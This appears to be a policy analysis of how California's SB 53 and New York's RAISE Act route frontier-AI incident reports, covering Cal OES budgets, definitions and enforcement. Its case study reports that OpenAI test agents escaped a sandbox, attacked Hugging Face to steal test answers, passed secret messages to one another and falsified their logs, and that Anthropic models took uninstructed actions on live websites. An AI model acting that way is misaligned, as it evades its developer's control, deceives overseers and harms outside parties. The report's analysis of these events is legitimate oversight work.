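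SB 53 does not remove the powers state agencies have under other laws, and agencies would use many of those powers in a real disaster. The powers would be less useful when there is a warning but no emergency, as with the falsified logs before the model reached the water plant.

### Two objections to secrecy

Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets the public request government documents. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits. The Legislature said that releasing these documents could endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with.

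The Chamber of Commerce and its allies thought quarterly reporting was unnecessary and feared that the protection was too weak. They warned in their letter that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from Cal OES, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the law could make people less safe. The risk of theft is real. The developers' own computers hold far more detailed material, but Cal OES gathers summaries from every leading developer in one place, and that collection could show an attacker where each company's oversight of its most capable models is weakest.

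The letter is less convincing where it cites the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the governor's academics published in June 2025. The quoted passage advises care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities and recommends giving advance notice to those who can fix them. That is a good reason to keep the summaries confidential, as the September amendments did, but not to withhold them from the state.

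Other critics object that outsiders cannot tell whether the system works. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that examined the bill, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* had earlier complained, after legislators removed the independent audits from the bill, that its enforcement relied more on "trust" than on "verify".

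I think this second objection is stronger, mainly because Cal OES could largely meet it without revealing anything an attacker could use. It could publish how many reports it received from developers and from the public, how long each review took, how many referrals it made to other agencies, and whether every large developer sent its summaries on time. The act does not require Cal OES to publish any of this, but it does not seem to prohibit it.

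### The Department of Technology's advice on definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to advise the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to update the law's scope by changing the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Wiener had first proposed to put the Frontier Model Division in this department.

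The Department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider comparable federal and international thresholds. Where a federal definition exists, the Department must follow it as far as the act's purposes allow. It must also consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the result. These aims can conflict. A computing threshold is fairly easy to apply in advance. A test based on what a model can do might identify dangerous models better, but often couldn't be applied until the model existed.

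The California Report had recommended mechanisms for changing the metrics themselves as well as the numbers. The July text partly did this by letting the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. The final act lets the Department only recommend changes, and the Legislature must pass a new law to make them. When Mission Local asked about the act's limits in 2026, a spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act does require an agency to propose updates regularly.

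The three definitions determine which companies and models the act covers. The Department has no duty to review the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", which determine what those companies must report. It may also have little evidence to work with, because it will see incident reports only if Cal OES chooses to share them. It probably cannot use Cal OES's first annual report either, since its own first recommendations are due by the day those annual reports begin.

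### Incident reports as evidence

The main argument for sending incident reports to a state office comes from the California Report. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the working group that produced it. Cuéllar later worked with Ziosi on the Carnegie study of how California is implementing the law. The group argued that governments in other fields learn from reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. It said that collecting similar reports for AI would narrow the gap between what companies and officials know, help both coordinate their response to hazards, and give legislators data on whether further regulation was worth its cost. The report recommended mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users, because using both would produce the most evidence.

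This argument is especially strong in California, where Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly for lacking an empirical basis. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of SB 53's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that the act was "evidence-generating policy", meant to help target later rules while nobody yet knows what the harms will be. A state that wants evidence before it regulates needs the companies to provide it, because they hold most of it.

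SB 53 broadly follows the recommendation, but its details are likely to make it a weak source of evidence. Reporting systems of this kind get a great deal of their information from near misses, which are far more common than disasters. SB 53 leaves most of them out because its final definition of an incident generally requires actual harm. The Assembly committee's July amendments would have required developers to report the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which would have produced much more data. The voluntary half of the system is also fragile, because Cal OES is allowed to ignore reports from the public.

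A year without reports could mean that nothing reportable had happened, that companies had read the definition narrowly, or that one of them had concealed something. The California Report warned that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their technology, and it recommended third-party assessment alongside transparency. Without such assessment, Cal OES has little to compare the companies' reports with.

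The internal-use risk summaries may be the better evidence. Five large developers reporting every three months would send Cal OES 20 summaries a year, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Over time, someone with the right training could compare how companies test for the same danger and notice when one stopped mentioning a risk. Cal OES would have to choose to do this work and find people able to do it.

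## The staff, money and record of California's Office of Emergency Services

For 2026-27, Governor Newsom proposed a budget of $3 billion and 1,914 positions for Cal OES, including two positions for SB 53. The agency mostly deals with fires, floods and grants, so how useful those two employees are depends partly on how much help the rest of the agency can give them.

### An agency built for disasters

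When a disaster is too big for a county, Cal OES coordinates the fire engines, rescue teams and other help that local, state and federal bodies send. It then represents California in dealings with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which reimburses much of the cost. Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for a budget hearing on 5 March, also lists among the office's responsibilities grants for crime victims and for security at nonprofit organizations, the state's homeland security strategy, and the 9-1-1 telephone system.

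The agency passes most of its $3 billion budget on to others. About $2.2 billion of the budget is federal money, and $483.9 million comes from the General Fund, the state's main account. About 641 people work on grants and disaster funding, which take up $2.4 billion of the total. Another 533 positions are in emergency management.

The agenda lists only 257 positions for public safety communications, which includes 9-1-1. This looks like a mistake, because the State of California's budget tables for the previous year show about 477 positions there and 257 in administration, and with those figures the agency's programs do add up to 1,914.

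### The cybersecurity center that hosts the portal

Cal OES links to the SB 53 incident-reporting portal from its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC). The portal also takes the confidential summaries of internal-use risks. Cal-CSIC therefore seems to handle the SB 53 work, although neither the page nor the budget documents name the unit that the two new employees will join.

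Cal-CSIC's ordinary job is to protect California's computer networks. In a January 2023 budget request, Cal OES and three other departments described the center's work in 2021. Its response team received 2,158 tickets, mostly tips and reports of possible security problems, and a little over 420 of them needed further analysis or a response. Its intelligence staff sent a morning bulletin to about 1,450 agencies and organizations. A new tracking system detected 526 malicious events before they became breaches. The center had 24 authorized positions at the time, shared among Cal OES, the Highway Patrol and the Military Department. The departments requested $28.7 million a year to keep nearly all of those positions and expand the work.

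Sorting 2,158 tickets is good practice for sorting incident reports, and some of the center's technical skills would also apply to this work. If someone stole a model's weights and people were hurt as a result, Cal OES would want to know how the thief got in and whether the same method would work elsewhere. Cal-CSIC's analysts routinely deal with such questions.

A report that a model had deceived its developer would be much harder for the center's analysts to assess. They would have to judge whether the company had interpreted the model's behavior correctly, whether the model was likely to do it again, and whether the risk of catastrophe had increased. The 2023 request describes no work like this. The analysts are also used to examining the affected network themselves, but the evidence about a frontier model stays with the company that built it.

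SB 53 does not list other AI developers among those who can receive an incident report, but Cal-CSIC's own statute may help with this gap. The statute, as reprinted by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the center to warn government agencies and "nongovernmental partners" of cyberattacks. If a model broke into a water plant's computers, Cal-CSIC could presumably describe the method to other utilities and AI companies without handing over the developer's report. It would have no such duty if the incident did not involve a cyberattack.

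Under the statute, the center's members also include the FBI, the Secret Service, the US Department of Homeland Security, the University of California and the state attorney general's office. The attorney general's office is especially useful for SB 53 because the attorney general brings the lawsuits. His office already has a representative in the center that hosts the portal, so a referral can go through an existing contact.

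By 1 January 2027, Cal-CSIC must also produce an "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook" with procedures for sharing information about threats. Companies that sell AI services to the state will have to share what they know about potential threats to those services and vulnerabilities in them. Others may take part voluntarily. The playbook could give the center earlier warnings than SB 53 does, since it covers even vulnerabilities that have not hurt anyone. But the mandatory part covers only services the state buys, so it excludes models that companies use only internally.

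### What the state expected to spend and what it spent

California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which legislators had when they voted on the bill, cited an Assembly Appropriations Committee estimate that Cal OES's ongoing costs might be in the "low millions of dollars annually", depending on how many staff it needed. The committee added that setting up the reporting system might involve significant one-time costs.

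In January 2026 the governor asked for $618,000 a year and two positions for Cal OES's work under SB 53. The final budget agreement in June granted both, according to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026). SB 53 thus has its own line in the Cal OES budget, but the amount is well below the forecast. The report also lists the money two other departments received for their work under the act.

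| Department | Forecast in September 2025 | Granted for 2026-27 |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Possibly low millions of dollars a year, plus set-up costs | $618,000 and two positions, continuing every year |
| Department of Justice (attorney general) | At least low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired enforcement staff | $2.2 million and eight positions, then $2.1 million a year |
| Department of Technology | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year | One permanent manager and $360,000 for one year |

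The Department of Justice received more than three times as much money as Cal OES. Its eight positions match the number it had said it needed when it was going to receive the incident reports. That job moved to Cal OES, but most of the money seems to have stayed with the department. There may be good reasons for this, since lawsuits against large companies are expensive and the attorney general must also report each year on what whistleblowers have told him. Still, the department now has far more staff for SB 53 than Cal OES, which is supposed to notice when something is wrong.

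Nobody has clearly explained why the Cal OES figure was so low. Senate Budget and Fiscal Review compared the agency's three requests for carrying out new laws with earlier estimates and found that all but the SB 53 request roughly matched. The administration replied that late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of the earlier analysis. That is hard to reconcile with the Assembly's estimate, which plainly covers the amended bill, though the administration may have meant an analysis from before September. The senators were not going to pursue the matter, because the agenda listed the request among the items that nobody would present at the hearing.

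Cal OES received $668,000 a year to help cities and counties plan for household pets during evacuations, slightly more than it received for SB 53. When legislators considered SB 833, a bill about state agencies' own use of AI systems, Cal OES estimated that it would need six positions, $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year afterwards, according to a California Legislature analysis. Part of that money would have paid for software and security monitoring, so the estimate is not directly comparable with the SB 53 funding.

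Cal OES also had no dedicated SB 53 funding for the first six months, because developers' duties began in January 2026 and the budget year that provided the money started in July. Neither budget document shows separate money for building the portal.

The $618,000 might be enough for routine work. Two people could carefully read 20 internal-use risk summaries a year while also running the portal and writing the annual report. A serious incident would require more staff, because keeping a single desk staffed day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees, without allowing for holidays. The two SB 53 employees would have to borrow colleagues, most of whom have never assessed an AI model.

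### Signs of AI expertise

At least one person at Cal OES has thought hard about the agency's job under SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study that Ziosi and others published in November 2026, advises California on how to implement the law, including how to triage information about AI incidents. It lists Michael Chen in its writing group, with a note that he did the work at the University of Oxford and is now at Cal OES. The note does not give his position, so he may or may not fill one of the two that the budget pays for.

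Cal OES also had some responsibility for AI before SB 53. A 2024 state law requires it to analyze, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. The agency would learn from such an analysis which power stations and water systems are most exposed to an attacker with a capable model, but not necessarily how to judge whether a particular model is capable or whether its developer has it under control.

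On 10 August 2026, Newsom announced an AI Cyber Defense Program inside Cal-CSIC. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026), the program will use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to attacks. Newsom also told every state agency to designate an AI cybersecurity officer and promised local governments better access to AI-enabled defenses.

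This program could be the most important addition to Cal OES's expertise, because people who use AI models daily to look for security holes learn what those models can do. They would read a developer's account of a model breaking into a computer system more skeptically. But the announcement does not include a budget or staff size for the program. It mentions SB 53 only as one of the governor's earlier achievements and gives the program no role in reviewing reports. The program's purpose is to defend California's networks, and that work could take up all of its staff's time.

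Cal OES's estimate for SB 833 included private-sector training to keep the six employees up to date with changes in AI. The training was sensible, but it suggests that the agency expected to get much of its knowledge of AI from outside. National AI safety institutes employ specialists to test models, and there is no public record of Cal OES having tested one.

### Other emergencies

The best argument for giving reports to an emergency office is that it can reach people quickly. Cal OES runs a 24-hour warning center and already knows whom to call at utilities, sheriffs' departments and federal agencies. Tina Curry, then its acting director, told senators in March that Cal-CSIC and the State Threat Assessment Center were in "real time connection" with federal partners and the intelligence community (CalMatters hearing transcript, *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5*, 2026).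 Cal-CSIC also gives classified briefings, so its staff have experience handling secrets. A new AI regulator would have needed years to build these contacts and habits.

Cal OES is most useful once somebody knows that there is an emergency. In the invented case of the falsified logs, it would be very useful on the afternoon when the model reached the water plant, but much less useful in the week before, when the company was still deciding what the gaps in the logs meant and the state needed someone who could question the company's conclusion.

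Curry also testified about the agency's many other duties. Its staff were still working in Los Angeles more than a year after the January 2025 fires. California had submitted almost 700 applications to FEMA for about $1.2 billion in public costs, and FEMA had committed roughly 4% of that. The agency was also preparing for the soccer World Cup that summer and the 2028 Olympics, and watching for threats connected with the war in Iran. Senator Kelly Seyarto asked whether smaller burned communities were waiting longer for help because Cal OES was "spread too thin". In her opening statement, Curry mentioned the three requests for carrying out new laws but did not name SB 53.

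Cal OES will often be handling a disaster when an AI report arrives. Normally this need not matter, since it can keep two people on SB 53 while everyone else responds to the disaster. But the SB 53 team would most need help from colleagues in a large AI incident, and a bad fire season could make them unavailable. Federal cuts may also add to the agency's work. Governor Gavin Newsom's office noted that the Trump administration had proposed cutting about $707 million from the federal cybersecurity agency, and that federal funding for a national service monitoring state and local networks ended in late 2025. Local governments that lose this help will probably turn to Cal-CSIC.

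Cal OES's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025), a self-assessment dated nine days before SB 53 took effect, listed workforce retention as the agency's only risk. Nearly 38% of employees were 50 or older, and the report warned that disasters and vacancies could further strain the remaining staff. The report did not mention AI, but this omission means little because the report was about internal management and did not list wildfires as a risk either.

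Cal OES also had three leaders during the months when it had to set up a new kind of work. Nancy Ward signed the self-assessment as director in December 2025, Curry was acting director by March, and Caroline Thomas Jacobs was director by August.

### The delayed 9-1-1 system

Cal OES's best-documented technical project, replacing California's 9-1-1 network, has gone badly. Emergency callers still depend on a system from 1973. Cal OES is supposed to move about 450 local dispatch centers to Next Generation 9-1-1, an internet-based system that can locate callers more accurately and accept photos and text messages.

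The agency first requested money for the project in 2018-19. It expected to finish by 2022 and to spend $132 million over five years, then about $40 million a year. According to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review, by March 2026 the state had spent $456.6 million, and 23 dispatch centers had moved some of their voice calls to the new network, but none had moved all of them. There were reports of lost calls, misrouted calls and outages, and Cal OES stopped adding centers around the end of 2024. It now hopes to finish in June 2030.

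Much of the trouble came from the design. Cal OES divided the state into regions with different service providers and hired another provider to back them all up, so that the others could carry on if one failed. In practice, dividing the work among companies delayed fixes. Cal OES's *Next Generation 9-1-1 Updated Roll Out* (2026) conceded that the complexity had cancelled out any gain in resilience, and proposed a single statewide network instead. In March, Curry had told senators that the agency had no budget request for the project. The document, dated ten weeks later, requested $141.9 million for one year and said the ongoing cost was still difficult to estimate.

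The $132 million and the $456.6 million are not quite comparable, because about $379 million of the spending went on monthly operating charges. The pandemic caused some of the delay. California has still paid a great deal for a network that carries few of its emergency calls, though all the dispatch centers use it for location and text information.

The problems with the 9-1-1 project are little evidence of whether Cal OES has the technical ability to administer SB 53. A website that collects filings from a handful of companies is far simpler than a telephone network for 450 dispatch centers, and a different part of the agency runs 9-1-1. The way Cal OES reported its difficulties is more relevant. Senate staff wrote that the agency's earlier updates "did not mention or understated significant challenges". The Legislative Analyst's Office found that Cal OES had not explained exactly what had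 gone wrong, what alternatives it had considered or what they would cost.

Legislators responded by demanding quarterly reports on 9-1-1 and paying for outsiders to check them. The Assembly Budget Committee listed up to $8.4 million for project oversight, $2 million for an independent technical evaluation and $1 million for an audit. The evaluation and audit together cost almost five times what Cal OES receives in a year for SB 53. Legislators will also depend on the agency's own account of its AI work, but the budget includes no comparable check on that account.

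### How many reports have arrived

There is no clear public figure for how many reports Cal OES has received. Neither the portal page nor the budget documents of March and June 2026 give one, so it is hard to say whether two positions are too few, or whether developers are using the portal at all.

The first official information should come in the annual incident report, which the Assembly Budget Committee expects by 1 January 2027. Johnson (2025), a CalMatters reporter, thought the report might help show how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction. The report need not cover the summaries of risks from internal use, so the public may still not know whether any large developer has sent one.

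## The July 2026 OpenAI attack on Hugging Face as a test of the California law

In July 2026, about six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Cal OES took the view that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

### The attack

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so it had switched off some of the safeguards built into its public products. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), nobody had told them to do this.

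About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models or applications. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

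John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told California legislators in August that three unusual conditions had combined: the agents had improvised a way to pass information between tests, one of the models was exceptionally persistent, and the safeguards were reduced. He stressed that these conditions were not typical of the products OpenAI sells. However, SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally.

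### What Cal OES said

The state gave its position on 10 August, at a joint hearing of two Assembly committees. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, whether the SB 53 portal had received any reports. According to CalMatters' transcript, Snow replied that his agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He did not say whether any reports had arrived.

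He also did not say which threshold he meant. OpenAI appears to exceed the thresholds for computing power and revenue, so he was presumably referring to the definition of a critical safety incident. Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them, including 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Her list left out deception, which can qualify without either, and Snow did not correct her.

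At the same hearing, OpenAI's Lindsay said he could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" of the attack until the company had finished investigating. Cal OES had announced that the law did not apply while OpenAI, which knew far more about the attack, was still declining to say whether it did.

In September, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that legislators never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is true, but it does not explain why this breach was exempt.

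### The attack and the four kinds of incident

| Kind of incident | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Agents got into some of OpenAI's own research systems. | No. Even if they had copied a model's weights, nobody was hurt. |
| Realized catastrophe | Agents carried out a cyberattack with no human directing them. | No. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. |
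| Loss of control | Hundreds of agents left their test environment and attacked another company. | No. Nobody was hurt. |
| Deception of the developer | Agents faked parts of their own activity logs. | Arguably. |

The attack seems to be exactly what "loss of control" describes, and only the injury requirement excludes it.

Deception is harder to rule out because it requires no injury. It has three conditions: deceiving the developer, doing so outside a test for deception, and showing materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought that the attack might meet any one of these conditions but doubted that it met all three.

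The evidence of deception has become stronger since then. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported after an investigation that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were merely using every available means to finish a task. But the act's criterion is "deceptive techniques", and falsifying a log seems to be one whatever the agent's purpose.

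Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. The wording supports them because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure whether a model could hack a practice target, not whether it would falsify records that OpenAI relies on.

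OpenAI's best defense is the requirement that the deception show materially increased catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk, as Arnold and Llerena pointed out, and an attack that injured nobody and cost little falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the test under the act is what the deception shows about future risk, not how much harm it has done. SB 53's list of ways a catastrophe could happen includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and this attack involved both. Faked logs could also keep a developer from noticing a worse attack in time to stop it. The act does not specify how large an increase in risk must be to count as material, or what to measure it against.

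OpenAI arguably had to report the attack, and Snow's statement was more confident than the law justified. But OpenAI also had reasonable grounds for not reporting. If the 15 days began no later than 21 July, a report was due by 5 August, before METR had published anything about the logs. If OpenAI learned of the faked logs only afterwards, it could have owed a report later. Cal OES has given no public sign that it reconsidered its position after METR published its findings.

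### The amendment that narrowed the definition

The injury requirement dates from the amendments of 5 September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen changes to the bill, one of which limited certain kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The committee did not name the kinds, but the final text applies the injury requirement to compromised weights and loss of control, so the amendment probably narrowed one or both of these.

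Legislators had little time to discuss the change. The Assembly sent the bill back to committee for a hearing on 11 September because it had changed so much since July. Each side could have two witnesses speak for two minutes each, according to CalMatters.

The committee's analysis does not explain this amendment, but there were reasons to want a narrower text. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that a company could be fined $1 million for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. A company usually knows whether somebody has been hurt, but engineers and lawyers can argue at length about whether it has lost control of a model. Lindsay made a similar point at the August hearing, saying that whether control has been lost depends on several factors, including whether humans could have contained the model's actions.

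Those are good reasons to define loss of control carefully, but weaker reasons to require a report only after an injury, because the state will probably hear about an incident that kills or injures people anyway. Arnold and Llerena made this objection, and added that a report is supposed to provide the information needed to judge how serious an incident was. The act often requires a developer to know how serious the incident was before it has to file.

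A wider definition might also have given the state some warning. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. If that activity amounted to a loss of control, and the law had required a report within 15 days even when nobody was hurt, Cal OES could have heard about it in June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the agency would have done anything useful with the report.

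Senator Wiener's public position shifted over the summer. In late July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, and that he had worked hard with the governor on a meaningful bill "that he would sign". In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, because under that bill an incident could become reportable in several ways.

He may well be right, since SB 1047 did not make reporting depend on an injury. But under that bill even a theft of weights was reportable only if it increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about risk as it can now under a similar test. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but by August it was asking California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

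### What OpenAI told Cal OES

There is no public evidence that OpenAI filed an incident report with Cal OES. The company was in contact with the agency by 10 August, but Snow did not say when the contact began or what OpenAI had disclosed. An OpenAI spokesperson said in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them. Snow acknowledged that the state knew of that summer's incidents through voluntary public disclosure rather than through a legal duty to report.

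OpenAI may have described the attack in one of its confidential summaries of internal-use risks. Snow told legislators that such summaries would help Cal-CSIC identify patterns that attackers might exploit, but he did not say whether any had arrived. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot check.

Cal OES responded to the attack. Snow testified that Cal-CSIC had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties, planned more meetings with them, and was coordinating with the FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency and other partners. It was also writing standard procedures for deciding how to respond to a report and which agencies to involve. These steps were sensible, but it would have been better to have the procedures ready when the law took effect in January.

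Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. The criticism is fair, because the act's four-item incident report could be much shorter than what OpenAI published. But a company can choose what to volunteer. California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

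### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs of its own tests. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the review found three cases in which the company's models had entered the systems of real organizations. An outside evaluator had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. One of the models involved was not a frontier model, so SB 53's reporting duty would not have covered what it did even if somebody had been hurt.

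In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its models on live websites. One model was supposed to practice on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) recounted that another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

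These incidents were much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and a longer list of reportable incidents would not have to include all of them. Neither the visa applications nor the false tip appears to have injured anybody or involved deceiving Anthropic, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. By contrast, voluntary federal guidance published in October counts as an incident any significant uninstructed action that compromises an operator's controls, even if it affects no one outside the company.

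A wider definition would not prevent delays like the one with the false tip. The model sent it in July, Anthropic noticed it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Because SB 53's 15 days run from discovery, a company with poor monitoring can report months after the event and still be on time.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta could act without an incident report. He announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

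The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, not SB 53. One, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight that it did not provide. The other, the public-nuisance law, covers interference with a community's shared rights. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

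He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return improperly obtained money. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, the penalties for 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, although a court might count many violations if it found that OpenAI had misled a large number of customers.

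OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true.

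SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frontier AI frameworks. The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not comply with "its own internal policies". If those policies were part of its framework, Bonta could perhaps have sued under SB 53 as well. He may also be able to rely on a breach of SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices.

The lawsuit shows that California can investigate and sue an AI company without using the state's reporting system. The complaint came nearly four months after OpenAI's announcement, which is quick for a lawsuit but much too slow for an emergency. Bonta's investigation also began with a public announcement. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, or OpenAI had not disclosed its role, he might have had no reason to investigate.

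### The definition and the agency

The failure lay mostly in the law's definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI had no duty to report a loss of control that hurt nobody, and more AI specialists at Cal OES would not have changed that. Snow told legislators that his agency was still evaluating the thresholds, but its narrow rulemaking power does not let it change them. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, Governor Newsom has since asked for recommendations on adding loss-of-control incidents to the definition.

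The attack was a weaker test of the agency's capacity, because Cal OES may never have had a report to review. The agency still had to decide whether the deception category applied, which required technical and legal judgment. METR's investigators discovered the faked logs only because OpenAI gave them inside access, and Cal OES had no power to demand the same. But it could have said on 10 August that it was too early to tell, as OpenAI did. Instead it gave a firm answer without explaining it, which suggests that it either lacked the expertise to see the difficulty or did not think the question worth pursuing.

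A wider definition would make this weakness matter more. Eighty extra reports would not overwhelm Cal-CSIC, which is used to sorting far more cybersecurity tickets, but its staff would have to work out which reports pointed to something dangerous. Bonta's office has subpoena power, and its complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, yet the complaint alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. Cal OES would ask for the same information with two dedicated employees and no subpoena power.

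## New York's office in the Department of Financial Services

The office that now administers the RAISE Act did not exist when the New York Legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The bill relied on two existing bodies, the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, New York's closest equivalent to Cal OES. Nine months later, the chapter amendment replaced them as recipients with a new office inside DFS. That office has stronger powers than Cal OES and can charge developers for its costs, but it did not make its first full-time hire until September 2026.

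### From an emergency agency to a financial regulator

Under the June 2025 bill, a large developer would have sent both agencies a redacted copy of its safety plan. Either agency could have asked for the full version, except for anything federal law required the company to withhold. Developers would also have reported safety incidents to both agencies within 72 hours. The theft or escape of a model's weights would have counted as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

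Governor Hochul objected in the signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened a veto, and MultiState credited the compromise to her negotiations with Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor. The Assembly passed the resulting amendment on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of that year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

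Hochul signed the tougher June version of the bill on 19 December, and it was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March. The amendment that postponed it to 2027 came eight days after that date, so on paper the June version seems to have been in force in New York for about a week.

New York's wish to match California explains much of the final text, but not the choice of DFS. California had just assigned its reports to an emergency agency, so matching it would have meant keeping the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

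More likely, Hochul wanted one office for several technology laws. In January 2026, she proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, within DFS to enforce a set of AI rules (Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026)). The law firm Ogletree Deakins linked the proposal to recent state laws on social media, algorithmic pricing, AI chatbots and computer-generated performers. By September, Hochul was describing DIGIT as the office that would receive RAISE Act reports.

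Kaitlin Asrow, then acting superintendent of DFS, told legislators in February that DIGIT would be a "stand-alone office supported by DFS" (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). The statute gives it less independence, placing it within DFS and requiring it to report to the superintendent. The head of a financial regulator will therefore make the final decisions on how the office handles AI reports. Its wider duties may also draw attention away from frontier AI safety, since complaints about chatbots and online prices will probably arrive every week, while a critical safety incident might not happen for years.

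### Registration

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the DFS office and paid its share of the office's costs. The New York State Senate text requires the statement to include:

- the company's names, its main address and its offices in New York;
- its major owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 5% of a privately held company now or held that much in the past five years, or at least 50% of a publicly traded one;
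- three people whom the state can contact.

These questions are typical of a financial regulator, and the answers would show who owns a company but very little about its models. However, the statement must also include any other information the office requires, so the office could ask which frontier models a company runs in New York and who monitors them.

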